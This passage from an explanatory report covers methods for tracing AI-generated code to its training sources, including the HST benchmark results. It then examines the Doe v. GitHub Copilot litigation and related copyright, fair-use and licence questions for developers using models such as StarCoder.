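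The second stage reorders those 100 using Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing removes comments and whitespace, hashes every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash in each group of four consecutive hashes as a fingerprint. Two texts that have any eight characters in a row in common therefore share at least one fingerprint. HST ranks the snippets by the Jaccard similarity between their fingerprints and those of the query.

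Gurioli and colleagues tested HST by searching 100,000 snippets for the sources of code fragments taken from The Stack v2. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 ÷ (position of the true source in the results), so a system that always ranks the true source second scores 50%.

| Fragment length | Average lines of code | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | SourceTracker alone | HST |
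|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 31.4% | 46.0% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| 240 tokens | 19.4 | 59.1% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

HST did well on passages of about six lines or more and poorly on one or two lines. The comparison probably exaggerates HST's lead over OLMoTrace, because OLMoTrace was tested on fragments with renaming applied, whereas the other systems' tests applied renaming only half the time. Heavier renaming had little effect on HST. Its average score across all lengths fell from 72.6% to 68.6% when the chance of replacing each frequently used name rose from 10% to 60%.

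These results may not carry over to real use. The full Stack v2 contains more than 3 billion files, about 30,000 times as many as the test collection, and the accuracy of both SourceTracker and Winnowing fell as the collection grew. The team tested search speed at larger sizes and extrapolated to billions of snippets, but did not test accuracy at that scale. The queries were also pieces of existing files instead of model-generated code, and every query had a source to find. HST returns a ranked list even when there is no source, and the experiment did not measure how often a developer would mistake an unrelated result for a source.

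If HST does find the right file, Software Heritage identifiers can help with attribution. The archive computes each identifier from a file's contents, so identical files have the same identifier. The Stack v2 includes these identifiers along with repository names, commit dates and detected licences, so a developer can trace a match back to its commits and their authors. *SWHForest* (2026), which describes a search system for large code collections, notes that recent datasets also link file identifiers to licences and records of copying between projects. These links could reveal an earlier owner when The Stack lists a project that copied the file. But the identifiers cover whole files, so they cannot trace a single function pasted into a new file.

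### Whether attribution requires disclosed training data

Gurioli and colleagues argue that no method can trace generated code to its source if the training data is secret. They therefore want AI companies to disclose their training data, or at least let people search it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models, but a developer can't search that summary for a particular function.

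A company could reply that developers can comply with a licence without its training data, because they can search public code for matches to the model's output. Copilot already runs this kind of search on GitHub, and *CodeGenLink* does it on the wider web by using a language model to find pages with similar code and then identifying their licences.

This reply is persuasive for well-known open-source code, where a public search will often find the project and its licence. It is weaker for code that has since disappeared from the web or was never public. Search results can also be poor. Gurioli and colleagues cite an evaluation in which up to 48% of the source links from Google's Gemini were unrelated to the code. *CodeGenLink* also acknowledges that code similar to a linked page did not necessarily come from it. Two programmers can write the same short function independently, so evidence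 that the model was trained on a file helps to distinguish copying from coincidence.

Companies could provide some of that evidence without publishing their data. Marone and Van Durme point out that a company could release a Bloom filter, which contains only hashes of short strings from its training set. Developers could use the filter to check whether a passage was probably in the training data, then use a public search to look for its owner and licence.

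## The GitHub Copilot lawsuit and the arguments over licences

A developer who traces generated code to its source still has to work out what the law requires. The main US case is *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, rejected the programmers' claim that Copilot illegally strips names and licences from their code. The court did not decide whether Copilot infringes copyright or whether the companies broke the licences. BigCode is not a defendant, but StarCoder can also reproduce licensed code without its notice, so StarCoder's users face the same questions.

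### The complaint

The programmers, who are suing anonymously, filed a proposed class action in November 2022. They had published code in public GitHub repositories under open-source licences. Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. The section protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. It bars people from intentionally removing or altering CMI without authority, and from distributing copies of a work knowing that its CMI has been removed. The ban applies only if they know, or have reason to know, that this will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

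The programmers sued under section 1202 instead of for ordinary infringement. A section 1202 claim does not require the owner to register the copyright first, and a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation instead of one sum for each work. At the lower figure, damages for 10,000 violations would total $25 million.

In *Appellants' Opening Brief*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), describe outputs nearly identical to their clients' code but without the copyright management information (CMI). Copilot also reproduced code from the game *Quake III*, and Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, reported that it produced large chunks of his code without attribution. The lawyers argue that even GitHub's own estimate of matches, about 1% of suggestions, would mean tens of thousands of violations. In *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), they add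 that one output included comments the first plaintiff had written in the code. That is good evidence that Copilot learned from this plaintiff's file, but it does not show how the CMI went missing.

### The identicality ruling

In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in northern California dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He let part of the section 1202(b) claim continue. The law firm Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that he accepted the programmers had properly alleged that the companies designed their programs to remove CMI from the output.

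The programmers then amended their complaint to add examples of near-identical output. The companies responded with a new argument that section 1202(b) applies only when the copy is identical to the original apart from the missing CMI. Tigar agreed and rejected the claim because the examples were not identical. The programmers amended the complaint again but still had no example of an identical copy, so Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim for good in June 2024.

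Other district courts had disagreed about this "identicality" requirement, so in September 2024 Tigar allowed an immediate appeal and paused the rest of the case. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the question as one of the first related to AI that a district court sent to an appeals court this way.

### Arguments for and against identicality

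The programmers objected to the rule first because Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical", although Congress used "identical copy" elsewhere in the DMCA. They also argued that the rule would let someone escape liability by deleting the author's name and changing one line. Their reply brief gives the example of a thief who tears the copyright page and the last chapter out of a book and then sells it. The thief has plainly removed CMI, even though the book is no longer identical.

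Publishers supported them. The News/Media Alliance, which filed a joint brief with the Authors Guild and two publishers' associations, objected that the rule adds words to the statute and is hard to reconcile with US obligations under international copyright treaties. STM, an association of academic publishers that joined the brief, warned that text is especially vulnerable because infringers can easily alter it or copy only part of it.

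On the other side, the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and CCIA argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that the law forbids removing CMI from an existing copy but does not require anyone to add CMI to a new work. Infringing works rarely include the original's CMI, so without this limit almost any infringement claim could also be brought as a DMCA claim. Plaintiffs could then avoid the registration requirement and perhaps the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

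The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more concerned about ordinary users. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) points out that many lawful uses leave out copyright management information (CMI), such as quoting a book in a review or showing thumbnails in search results. A court may find such a use fair, but often only after an expensive trial. An identicality rule lets a judge dismiss a weak claim before the defendant feels pressure to settle. The brief cites a case in which a court awarded $500,000 for eleven uses of one photograph.

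Some open-source advocates disagreed with the EFF about Copilot. The Free Software Foundation called the product "unacceptable and unjust" in 2021, and the Software Freedom Conservancy urged developers to leave GitHub the following year. The programmers' lawyers similarly argue that open source depends on the property rights behind its licences.

The torn-book example is persuasive against a strict rule, but GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI no longer defended one by the time of the appeal. They argued instead that differences between the copy and the original are strong evidence that nobody removed anything. The example does not settle the case against Copilot, because the thief undisputedly started with a complete book, while the two sides disagreed about whether Copilot's output begins as a copy with a notice on it.

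### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Judge Eric Miller's opinion for the appeals court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, dated 16 September 2026, begins with the programmers' allegations (Miller, 2026). According to their complaint, Copilot learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of code and uses them to produce the most likely completion of a prompt.

The companies had argued that the programmers lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because they had shown only that Copilot might copy their code. The companies also complained that the programmers had created the examples themselves by prompting Copilot. The court found that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Standing is also at issue in *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI*, a separate CMI case before the New York-based Second Circuit. The court scheduled argument for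 March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases.

The programmers lost on their theory that Copilot's output violates section 1202(b) when it reproduces their code without the notice. The court held that, by their own allegations, Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright management information (CMI), so it does not remove CMI from a copy. Similarly, a programmer who retypes a function from memory without its header may have infringed copyright, but has not removed the header from a copy.

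The reasoning about a "new work" makes more sense as a statement about how Copilot produced the passage than about how original it is, since the passage matches an old one almost word for word. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that, under the ruling, similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed CMI. That evidence is most useful when nobody knows how the defendant made the copy. It is less useful here because the complaint had already described Copilot as generating its output.

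The court declined to consider the programmers' input theory, that the companies deleted notices from copies of the code before training on them. It ruled that the programmers had forfeited this argument. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Their reply brief, however, lists passages in the complaint that they said raised the argument.

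The input theory fits the word "remove" better, because deleting a notice from a downloaded file changes an existing copy. But the programmers had little direct evidence that the companies had done this. In their opening brief, they concede that how the companies removed the CMI is "not yet fully clear", and say that early versions of Copilot often reproduced licence texts along with the code. The notices must therefore have been in at least some of the training data. The theory would also be weak against BigCode, because StarCoder2 reproduces licence texts more readily than the code they cover.

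A future plaintiff would also have to show that deleting copyright management information (CMI) would enable or conceal infringement, which is difficult if the training was fair use. A California judge rejected a similar claim against Meta in June 2025, saying it made no sense for Congress to excuse a fair use and then punish the user for deleting "some boilerplate". In another case against Meta, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that the company removed CMI from art used for training, but Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist could amend the claim.

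Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. Anthropic cited the decision the next day in its defence against music publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* … (2026).

The decision leaves two contract claims, which the district court had paused during the appeal. The programmers say that the companies broke the open-source licences and that GitHub broke a promise in its terms of service not to sell users' code. These claims, and the wider dispute over generated code, depend on three questions that the Ninth Circuit did not answer.

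### Whether training needs permission

The case for requiring permission has four premises:

1. Training involves copying the code.
2. Copyright gives the owner control over copying.
3. The licence does not allow this copying.
4. No exception, such as fair use, allows it either.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since model developers download whole files and process them repeatedly. The third is weaker for open-source code than for books. The MIT licence permits copying, so a company that keeps the notices in its training files probably complies at that stage. Even the GPL attaches most of its conditions to distribution and leaves private copying largely unrestricted. The third premise does hold for the unlicensed code that BigCode included in The Stack v2, so BigCode would need a copyright exception to copy it.

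In the United States that exception would probably be fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two California judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. Judge William Alsup did not extend this finding to pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, but warned that such training would often be illegal. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked for permission to appeal.

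Neither case closely matches that of a code model that memorises. The authors suing Anthropic did not allege that its model gave users infringing copies, and Meta's model could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. StarCoder2's exact completions of training passages could make a fair-use defence harder. But code is functional, and the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision for Google against Oracle suggests that courts will excuse more copying of code than of novels.

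The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether training StarCoder or Copilot was fair use. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full court to reconsider.

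### Whether a reproduced passage infringes

Even if a court ruled that training is lawful, some outputs could still infringe copyright. To prove that an output infringes, the copyright owner must show that the passage is protected, that it came from the owner's code, and that neither a licence nor an exception permits the copy.

Copyright does not protect a method, or code that almost any programmer would write the same way. A long function with unusual structure and comments is therefore much more likely to be protected than a short loop, which often is not. Evidence that the model trained on the file containing the code makes copying easier to prove.

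Under US law, a developer can be liable for copyright infringement without knowing about the original code, although a court may reduce the damages if the infringement was innocent.

The model itself may also contain a copy, and two European courts ruled differently on this in November 2025. A Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model and that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The ruling was open to appeal.

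The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge found that the model did not store the photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty later received permission to appeal the ruling about the model.

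The rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that closely matched particular lyrics, while the London court accepted that Stable Diffusion had learned from the images without storing them. StarCoder can reproduce passages of its training code, which makes it more like the Munich case. If a court applied the Munich reasoning to those passages, anyone distributing StarCoder might also be distributing copies of MIT-licensed code and might have to include the licence's notices. But code often has weaker copyright protection than lyrics, and neither ruling binds a US court.

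### Whether leaving out the notice breaches the licence

A copyright owner can claim that leaving out an attribution notice is a breach of contract or copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that attribution terms in an open-source licence could be conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who ignores such a condition loses the licence's protection and may be liable for infringement.

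For a contract claim, the programmers must show that the companies agreed to the licences, that the notice requirement covers the model or its output, and that leaving out the notice caused harm. GitHub can dispute the first point by arguing that it relied on its terms of service, which give it certain permissions to use uploaded code, instead of the open-source licences. OpenAI has a weaker basis for that argument because users agreed to those terms with GitHub, not OpenAI. Under GitHub's terms, users also do not give it the right to sell their content, but it is unclear whether selling access to a model trained on code counts as selling the code.

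The second step depends on the licence and the length of the match. The MIT licence requires the notice in copies and "substantial portions", but does not define the latter term. The general features of Python that a model learns would not qualify, while a complete copied module probably would. The third step may also be difficult, because the programmers gave their code away for free. They lost credit and control over its reuse, and these harms are real but hard to value in money.

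### A StarCoder user with a match to MIT code

Suppose StarCoder writes a 60-line date parser for a developer, who then finds the same parser, including its comments, in an MIT-licensed repository. Whether BigCode needed permission to train on that file makes little difference to the developer. A fair-use ruling would cover BigCode's copying during training, but the developer makes a separate copy by putting the parser into a product.

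The unusual comments make coincidence unlikely, so the developer should assume the parser is a copy. They can usually comply with the licence by including its text and the copyright notice with the product. If the parser makes up most of a small library, it is very likely a substantial portion. If it comes from a project of 50,000 lines, the notice may not be required, but adding it takes little effort. Including the notice and licence text works only if the repository's owner had the right to license the parser.

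A developer who never saw the licence probably did not agree to it as a contract. That offers little protection, because without the licence the developer needs another legal basis for copying the code.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, shipping the parser exactly as StarCoder produced it is unlikely to count as removing CMI. If StarCoder also reproduced the author's copyright header and the developer deleted it, that would be much closer to the removal that section 1202 forbids, though the owner would still have to prove the required knowledge.

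A developer who finds the source and knowingly leaves out the notice may be a wilful infringer, for whom US damages can reach $150,000 for each work registered in time. This gives companies a perverse reason not to check for a source, although courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.
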